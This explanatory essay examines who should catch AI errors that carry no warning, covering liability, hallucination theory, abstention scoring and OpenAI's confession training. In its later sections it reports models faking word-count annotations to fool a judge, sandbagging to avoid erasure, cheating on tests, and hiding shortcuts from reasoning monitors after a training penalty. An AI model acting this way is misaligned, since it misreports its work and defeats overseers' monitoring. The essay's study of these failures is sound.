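# Who is responsible for checking AI outputs when models do not flag their own errors

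## What it means for an AI not to flag an error, and who could check

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write false statements in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones, and readers usually can't tell from the text which is which. An *unflagged error* is a false or faulty output with no sign, specific to that output, that it may be wrong. Such errors appear in legal filings, customer service and search results, and someone has to catch them or bear the loss.

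In an invented example, a woman buys a £200 coat from an online shop and asks the shop's chatbot how long she has to return it. The chatbot replies, "You can return your coat for a full refund within 60 days of delivery." The shop's real limit is 30 days. She sends the coat back on day 45, and the shop refuses to refund her.

The company that built the model and offers it to others is the *developer*. The shop, which used the model to serve its customers, is the *deployer*. (EU law calls the developer a provider, and economists often call the deployer an operator.) The woman, who asked the question and read the answer, is the *user*. Suppose the coat was for her brother, who had already paid her for it and is left with a coat that doesn't fit. He is an *affected third party*, someone the output harmed although he neither built nor used the system. The roles can overlap. For example, a lawyer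 who asks a chatbot for precedents is both user and deployer.

People who argue over who is "responsible" for the coat may mean different things: who could have detected the error, who had a duty to check, or who pays if nobody did. These can be different parties, so inferring one from another ("the shop could have caught it, so the shop should pay") is sometimes fair but needs an argument. The shop could have spotted the mistake most easily, since it wrote the refund policy. Small print under the chat window may make checking the customer's job. And if the brother decides that £200 isn't worth a quarrel, he pays, however a court would have ruled.

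### Warnings and flags

That line of small print is a *general warning*, a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. Because it appears under every answer, it can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Flags on particular answers can help if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. With only a general warning, a customer who wants to be safe has to check all 1,000. Now suppose the chatbot flags 80% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones, which comes to 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. A flagged answer then has about a 30% chance of being wrong (40 out of 135), and an unflagged one about a 1% chance (10 out of 865). The customer can catch 80% of the errors by checking only the 135 flagged answers. But the absence of a flag now gives some assurance that an answer is right,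 including for the 10 wrong answers that were not flagged.

Flags can be hard to design well because users interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about confidence indicators, such as an "85%" beneath a reply. Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One interviewee assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so users didn't need to. In the team's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators had a small effect on how people judged a chatbot, and the effect vanished once they learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured perceptions, such as trust and perceived accuracy, not whether a flag would lead people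 to check the answer.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle wrong answers from AI advisers. It found that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited.

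### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

*Hallucination* is the common word for a plausible but false statement from a generative model. Blanchard and colleagues define it as output that is plausible but "unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence base, or decision context". The coat example fits this definition, since sixty days is an ordinary refund period and the same sentence would have been true of some other shop. Not every unflagged error is a hallucination, though. If the shop had loaded last year's policy into the system and the chatbot had repeated it faithfully, the customer would have been just as misled, but the mistake would have been the shop's.

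The word also has critics. University of Edinburgh guidance from March 2026 notes that it falsely suggests human activity and "shifts responsibility away from AI developers". The same guidance tells readers that they are responsible for due diligence on the outputs they share. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they differ in whether they emphasize the responsibility of developers or users.

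The bluntest way for a model to flag that it might be wrong is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or replying that it doesn't know. Models often guess instead, largely because of how developers train and score them. Abstaining can also mean giving fewer correct answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A model that knows many facts may still be poor at abstaining when it doesn't know. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat every other model in one test of factual recall, but ranked only 15th on a companion measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have refused or admitted ignorance.

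*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a large set of answers rather than any single one. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader find the 30% that are wrong. For that, the stated confidence also has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

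### Who is able to detect the error

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tried to measure how well a careful reader could spot errors from the text alone in answers from the small language model that Apple ships on its devices and opens to app makers. Of 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, only 858 were right. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using fifteen features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Stated confidence did not help because it was near 99 almost regardless of accuracy.

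This result comes from one model of about 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a frontier model would get far more of the questions right. A reader who knows the subject also has an advantage the classifier lacked. But most people ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and reading more attentively would not have helped them.

Asking the model the same question more than once did help. Pandey and colleagues drew several answers to each question and withheld the reply whenever the answers disagreed. The rate of confident inventions fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions that still got an answer rose from 43% to 83%. A deployer could use the method because it needs no access to the model's internals, though it takes extra computation and leaves some questions unanswered. It will miss any error that the model repeats consistently, such as a wrong deadline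 taken from a shop's outdated policy file.

How well each party can detect an error depends heavily on what it can compare the answer with. The developer can measure how often its model invents things, but has probably never seen this shop's refund policy. The shop has the policy and could test the chatbot on a hundred refund questions before launch. The customer sees a single answer, though she could perhaps find the true terms in two clicks if she thought to look, while her brother sees nothing until the refund fails.

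*Human oversight* is an arrangement in which a person can review, correct or reject what an AI system produces. An employee of the shop might approve each reply before it goes out, though this removes much of the benefit of a chatbot, or read a sample afterwards. Assigning someone to check doesn't guarantee that they will, because people tend to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, which is known as automation bias. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, which studies often lump together. A person can doubt an answer and rely on it anyway, or try to verify it and still miss the error.

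### Who has a duty to check, and who pays

A duty to check can come from a contract, a statute, professional rules or the general law. Contracts between developers and deployers tend to assign it explicitly. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the business customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for its use. OpenAI doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the customer must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over the customer's application. OpenAI's *Business Terms* specify that the evaluation includes human review "as appropriate". Terms like these apply only between the two companies that agreed to them. They don't decide what the shop owes its customer, and the brother has no agreement with either company.

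Under *fault-based liability*, which in English law mainly means negligence, a person has to pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that sets out how English law applies to new technology, covered AI in a statement of July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a person is negligent if they owe a duty of care, fall short of the required standard, and so cause foreseeable harm. For the coat, the dispute would be over whether a reasonable shop would have tested its chatbot on refund questions. The customer's own carelessness can reduce what she recovers, though Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* adds that a non-commercial user is less likely than a commercial one to count as careless. Fault-based liability leaves a gap when everybody took reasonable care and the answer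 was wrong anyway. In that case, CMS's *UKJT consultation* says, "losses usually lie where they fall", meaning on whoever suffered them. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised a similar concern in July 2025 about cases where "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

Under *strict liability*, whoever is liable for a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, even if they took all reasonable care. The injured person still has to show that there was a defect. This is difficult with a chatbot because everyone knows that these systems are sometimes wrong, so it is unclear whether one wrong date is a defect or ordinary performance. The law also limits which products and losses count. CMS explains that the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal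 injury and certain property damage, and applies to AI only when it is part of a tangible product. The Act therefore covers neither a chatbot on a website nor a lost refund. Freshfields notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does include standalone software.

### Two basic positions, and the ground between them

The best reason for leaving the checking to users is that they know the purpose and the stakes. Someone may ask about a 60-day deadline out of curiosity or to decide whether to risk £200, and only they know which. A developer that had to verify every answer to the standard of its most demanding use would do a lot of checking on answers that nobody acts on. In *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* (2025), ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, compares the customer to a driver, who is ultimately responsible for how they operate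 the car. The comparison overstates the user's position a little, because a driver can see the road, while a user who knows the stakes can judge how much checking is worthwhile but can't tell from the stakes which answer is false.

The argument for making developers answer for errors is that they control the system and know its error rates. They decide how to train it, how readily it declines to answer and what the interface shows. They can also discover things that no customer could learn from a chat window. In testing its Opus 5 model, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Outsiders get only some of this information. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document in which OpenAI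 should explain how it tested the model, does not always do so properly. Knowing the error rate gives a developer good reason to fix the model or add flags, but the developer still doesn't know that this shop's limit is 30 days.

Responsibility can also be divided between developer and deployer in many ways. For example, the developer could be responsible for the error rate and for honest flags, and the deployer for testing the system on its own business. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use an economic model to compare making developers liable with making operators (deployers, in the terms used here) liable. They find that the best rule can change as the technology evolves, and that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. If reading the chatbot's replies would cost the shop more than the occasional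 refund, the shop will pay the refunds and leave the replies unread. The customer will get her £200 back, but the next customer will still read that she has 60 days.

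## Why language models guess without saying so

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offers an influential explanation of why models guess. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such answers to the two stages of model training. The first stage makes some false statements nearly unavoidable, and the second rewards the model for guessing when it could have abstained.

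### False statements from true text

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the developer trains the model on a large collection of text until the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text roughly match how often such text occurs. Some of the text is false, and the model will reproduce some of the falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model would make errors even if every training document were true.

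Their proof compares writing with sorting. Take true statements from the training source, mix in an equal number of plausible false ones chosen at random, and ask which are which. Any language model can serve as the sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off, and reject it otherwise. Let V be the number of true statements and E the number of plausible false ones, and put the cut-off at 1/E. Then

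$$\text{share of output that is false} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting error rate} \;-\; \frac{V}{E} \;-\; \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it would accept and how often those statements occur in the training source.

The reasoning is short. A sorter can fail by accepting false statements. Each one it accepts has a probability above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all the false statements, the model will produce them at least a tenth of the time. A sorter can also fail by rejecting true statements. If the ones it rejects make up a tenth of real text, a calibrated model must draw about a tenth of its own output from the statements it rates as unlikely. True statements can't account for much of that tenth, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly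 all of it is false. (The 2 is there because true and false statements each make up half of the sorting test.)

If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, only one of 365 possible dates is right, and no pattern distinguishes it from the others. The sorter therefore does no better than a coin toss at telling right from wrong dates, and under the formula, a model that names a date has an error rate of nearly 100%.

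A model could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but δ would be large because almost nothing in the training text looks like that. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its training score.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a pretrained model will get facts like birthdays wrong. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species logged only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday, which appears in thousands of places, but they may get wrong a birthday that appears only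 in a single obituary. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the data grow. With 20% of facts seen once and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion.

A small online shop's refund limit is a fact of this kind. It may appear on only one web page, and it cannot be worked out from other shops' limits.

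The theory uses a limited definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a fact as anything the document source could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones, but it does so by assuming that the training data contains no errors. It therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that repeats last year's refund policy, although Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to raise error rates further.

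"Why Language Models Hallucinate" rejects the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed list of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The paper's mathematical lower bound on errors applies to *base models*, which have been through pretraining only. Whether the finished product still guesses depends on what the developer does after pretraining.

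### Why grading rewards a guess

In the second stage, *post-training*, the developer refines the base model, partly to make it more truthful. Developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

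When answers are marked only right or wrong, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. On nine of the ten benchmarks, a model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one with the same knowledge that abstains when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for mistakes. Each question would state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

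$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 60% sure, the sums come out as follows.

| Confidence target (*t*) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
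| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Stating the confidence target in the question is new, as is doing so in mainstream benchmarks rather than in a separate hallucination test that developers can ignore. If the penalty is hidden, nobody can say whether a model that guesses often is better than one that often abstains, because the first scores higher under a light penalty and the second under a heavy one. If the question states the target, one model can do best at every target by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds that target. Testers can check this by raising the target and seeing whether the error rate falls.

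Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it causes, but Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical for a benchmark because the harm depends on the application and its users. A deployer is better placed to choose the penalty. A coat shop, for example, could instruct its chatbot to answer refund questions only when it is at least 90% sure, and the developer would be responsible for supplying a model that follows that instruction.

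This half of the argument rests on simple arithmetic and a survey of ten benchmarks. It includes no experiment in which a change in scoring made a model more honest. In this account, the blame falls broadly on "the field" and its leaderboards, even though each developer decides what to reward in its own training and could penalise wrong answers now, whatever the public benchmarks do. The developer would then drop a few places on a leaderboard, which may be enough to deter it.

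Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. The proposed rule is also crude, because it counts both a biography with one wrong date and a wholly invented one as wrong answers.

### Signals of doubt

A model can abstain at the right times only if something in its workings differs between well-grounded answers and made-up ones. Researchers have tested several candidates for this difference.

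The most direct internal sign of a model's uncertainty is the probability it computes for each *token*, the word or part of a word that it writes next. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model from scratch only on Classical Chinese, then gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events and 92 of invented ones. They measured perplexity, which rises as the probability the model assigns to a text falls. It averaged 31 for the real events and 75 for the invented ones. It averaged 133 for another 92 descriptions of real people doing fictional things, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying. Scores varied widely within each group, so a single score wouldn't settle whether an event was real, but on average the probabilities clearly differed between real and invented events.

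The model expressed doubt less often when questions were unfamiliar, in 3.5% of responses compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. Chen and colleagues call this gap only suggestive and attribute it to polite convention, since officials in the old texts say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. They ran similar tests on seven English and Japanese models. Six of the eight models had lower perplexity on real events than on invented ones, but none expressed more doubt about the invented events. The largest model had about 1.6 billion parameters and none had been through post-training, so the results concern the effects of pretraining alone. They fit the view that developers have to teach a model to say "I don't know".

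Token probabilities have practical drawbacks too. They drop when a fact can be phrased in many ways, even if the fact is certain. Many developers don't give customers access to them. Post-training can also make them less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

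Anyone who can type a question can instead ask the model how sure it is, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 100 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They dropped one question whose official answer was disputed. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

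| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated in a second request | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of confidence stated with the answer and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

In the newer test, the models' stated confidence did very well, unlike that of the small Apple model that Pandey and colleagues tested. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different questions could have changed the scores a lot. When the same team had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about people's lives, its average confidence was 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted, a gap so narrow that a reader would struggle to act on it.

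Checking whether repeated answers agree worked less well here than it did for Pandey and colleagues, who used it to catch nearly all of that model's confident inventions. In the trivia test, DeepSeek repeated its original mistake in all three further answers for four of its nine errors, and Claude did so for two of its eight. One of these repeated mistakes was a wrong origin for the ambulance. The results probably differ because a weak model makes up a new answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, while a stronger model's remaining errors are more often misconceptions that it repeats. If so, asking again will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

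Models can also signal doubt in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) studied five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Some models' hedges and emphatic phrases tracked accuracy perfectly, while other models sounded surer when they were wrong. The words are also vague. In studies of human speakers, "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%. OpenAI has instead tried training a model to report its own failures.

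### How often the models of late 2026 abstain

Some tests now subtract points for wrong answers. One is AA-Omniscience, run by the company Artificial Analysis, which has hard factual questions in areas such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a target of 0.5. A separate "hallucination rate" measures how often a model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part, among the questions it didn't get right. The name is slightly misleading, because a rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of answers are false.

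*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that only three leading models scored above zero on its test when it appeared in November 2025. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all the questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, answered more questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%.

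Scores have since risen steeply, mostly because models answer more questions correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, slightly more than Fable 5. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. The extra wrong answers offset the extra right ones, so its net score stayed level.

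Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, has a revised set of questions that leaves out those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers right. That implies about 12% wrong and 9% declined or partly answered, so when Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. The change of questions makes the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro's 88% less exact, but it is not enough to explain a drop of that size.

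Cautious models give up some correct answers. Neither Gemini model is among the top three on net score, so neither can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. If a wrong answer lost nine points, as with a target of 0.9, Fable 5.2's results would give it a score of about −29, while a model with a 4% hallucination rate would stay above zero if it got more than about 27% right. Fable might abstain more if someone told it about the heavier penalty, which is the argument for stating the target. A developer trying to maximize the net score would still release a model like Fable, while a hospital might prefer one like Gemini.

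These figures suggest that some models do signal when they may be wrong. The best models decline almost every time they lack an answer, at least on this test, and others state lower confidence when they are wrong if someone asks. But the behaviour varies so much between models, and between successive versions of one model, that users can't assume an answer is right because it has no warning unless they know which model is answering. The test also measures recall of hard facts, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often models are wrong on everyday questions or when they draw on a web search.

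A model that answers an easy question correctly once may get it wrong on the next try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The tasks came in groups of four, each an original and three close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and across the variants. The best model reached 92.4% on this stricter test. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

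These numbers overstate how often models fail on simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Visual tasks produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on these than on text tasks. The gap between results on one try and on every try still matters for anyone who checks by sampling. If the coat shop asks its chatbot a hundred refund questions before launch and every answer is right, it has learned less than it may think about how the chatbot will answer the same questions when customers word them differently.

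The five best models also solved every group of tasks on at least one try, so they often failed at things they could do. Asking twice might expose many of these failures, though not the ambulance mistake, which was repeated.

### What products show the user

Little of this reaches people reading a chat window. The most common sign they see is a warning that is always displayed, and its wording could be identical for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

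Source links are more useful because they show the reader where to look. A link from the chatbot's refund answer to the shop's returns page would let the customer find the 30-day limit in one click. But the page may be out of date or may not support the sentence beside the link. Chatbots can also misidentify the source. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Models have improved a good deal since then, but the reader still has to open the link to check the source.

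Some products mark individual claims. In September 2023, Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, a button that ran a web search on a finished answer. It highlighted statements in one colour if the search found similar content and in another if it found different content or none. Such highlights show whether a statement agrees with the web, which isn't the same as whether it is true. They also appear only if the user presses the button, which someone with no reason to doubt the answer probably won't do.

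A percentage beside the answer, like the "85%" that Warren and colleagues showed their interviewees, needs no button. It can rank answers well if the underlying signal is as good as stated confidence was in the trivia test. But the number also depends on how the model is asked for it, which the user never sees. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded only the request for a confidence score, for instance by asking how likely the answer was to be wrong instead of right. Rewording moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across the 80% threshold, so a product that flags everything below 80% would have marked those answers differently.

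## OpenAI's attempt to train a model to report its own failures

A reader can learn from a confidence score that an answer is doubtful, but not what is wrong with it. To get more specific information, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, to follow its answer with a report on where that answer fell short. They call this report a *confession* in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025).

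### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first answers the user as usual. Whoever runs the model then uses a system message to request a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction and goal that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer met each one and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

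In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to write a letter by a famous chef who is trying a new sport, in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its written reasoning before answering, the model noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and settled for an approximation. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences, as if it had counted, which would have reassured someone who saw only the letter. In the confession, it marked the description of the sport as done and the word counts as failed, and pointed out that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

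During training, a second model, the judge, scores the confession on whether its list of goals is complete, its assessments are accurate and it reports every uncertainty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a coding test without being caught therefore keeps the reward for the code and can earn another by admitting that it cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds.

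OpenAI rewards the answer and the confession separately because the reward for an answer has to cover correctness, style, helpfulness and safety at once. Admitting a failure in the answer can lower that reward, much as writing "I don't know" lowers the score on a test graded only right or wrong. The confession is a separate output in which the model is rewarded for admitting the failure.

### Whether honesty is the easier strategy

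Barak and colleagues expect honest confessions to receive more reward than false ones, though they concede that a model that can fool the judge of its answers could presumably fool the judge of its confessions too. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will then favour the trick. If denying the trick in the confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, training will favour an honest confession as long as it has a better than 50% chance of convincing the judge. That should be easy, because the model can point to the line of code that does the trick, and the judge can check that specific claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

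OpenAI tested this on word-count tasks like the chef's letter, using a judge that was bad at counting to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false annotations, so the judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator found the answers getting worse. The confessions improved over the same period, and by the end the model reported nearly all of its failures to comply.

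So a weak judge doesn't always corrupt both the answer and the confession. But word counts are a favourable case, because a judge that can't reliably count the words in every sentence of a letter can still check one sentence once the confession points to it. The judge could therefore easily confirm an honest confession.

Other failures are harder to explain. Training rewards admitting a shortcut only if the judge is more likely to credit a true admission than to accept a report that omits the shortcut. If the judge would catch a subtle shortcut only 1% of the time but fails to credit 5% of true admissions, omitting the shortcut succeeds 99% of the time and admitting it succeeds 95% of the time, so training would favour omission. The model might also learn to list a few trivial faults, which look candid, and leave out the serious one.

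Critics of the method see this as a case of *eliciting latent knowledge*, an older problem in AI safety. In their view, training on a judge's approval may teach a model to report what the judge would believe, even when the model has information that contradicts it. A developer can give the judge more computing time or penalise omissions heavily, but the penalty works only on omissions the judge discovers.

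### What GPT-5 Thinking admitted

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were unlike those in its confession training and that tend to lead models to cheat, scheme, disobey instructions or make up facts. DeepLearning.AI's *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports 12 evaluations, including an impossible assignment to write a script that runs in essentially zero seconds. In 11 of the 12, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved.

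OpenAI's headline figure is a 4.4% chance, averaged across its evaluations, that the model fails and does not confess. This is a share of all answers, not of failures, so the proportion of failures the model admits depends on how often it fails. With a 4.4% rate of unconfessed failures, a model that fails on half of its answers admits about 91% of its failures, while one that fails on a tenth admits only 56%.

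For factual errors, DeepLearning.AI gives a fuller breakdown, covering five evaluations for hallucination.

| | Confessed to a hallucination | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The four shares add up to 95.3%, so anything calculated from them is approximate. The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the answers where it hadn't. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, a flag with these rates would catch about 47 of the wrong answers and also mark about 196 right ones. The customer would have to check about 243 answers, four out of five of them correct. The rates could differ a lot in ordinary use, because these tests provoked hallucinations in more than 40% of answers.

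The model sometimes confessed to *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. In an example from VentureBeat, it took a test with a hidden rule that its knowledge would be erased if it scored above 50%. It answered half the questions wrong and concealed this in its main answer, then wrote in its confession that "we sabotaged half of them."

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to report failing a specific goal and less likely to report only that it was unsure. Results on a sandbagging test seemed to get worse, but most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model reported submitting wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below a score limit.

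### Known shortcuts and unrecognised mistakes

Suppose the coat shop instructs its chatbot to look up the refund policy before answering. The lookup fails, and the chatbot writes "60 days" anyway. This error is a *known shortcut*. The failed lookup is in the text available to the model, so an honest confession could report that the chatbot never found the policy.

Now suppose the lookup works but returns last year's policy, and the chatbot repeats that policy's 60-day limit. In its confession, the chatbot reports that it followed every instruction, which is consistent with the information it had. This error is an *unrecognised mistake*. In both cases, the customer reads the same sentence without a flag.

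Confessions can reveal shortcuts a model knows it took, but not mistakes it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from such mistakes or from ambiguous instructions. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports experimental evidence of the same limit. Models can retract their own wrong answers but seldom do. Reading and altering the models' internal states showed that retraction depends on whether the model internally treats the answer as correct. If it does, it usually lets the answer stand. The same mechanism operates in models given further training on examples.

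GPT-5 Thinking still reported 93% of its hallucinations, probably because many of them were somewhere between a known shortcut and an unrecognised mistake. A model that makes up a birthday has no information about the true date, but it may have an internal signal that the date is a guess, which is enough for it to report that the answer is poorly supported. The false alarms fit this explanation, since a doubtful guess is sometimes right. A widespread misconception, such as the ambulance mistake in the trivia test, would be much more likely to go unreported.

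A developer can therefore train a model to admit shortcuts it knows it took and some of its guesses. To catch a mistake the model doesn't recognise, someone has to compare the answer with a source the model didn't have. At the coat shop, that person is an employee who knows the limit is now 30 days.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google ran something close to the opposite experiment when it accidentally extended a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% by the end.

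Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so the accident didn't affect Gemini 4 Argon. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for these words would have thought it was improving.

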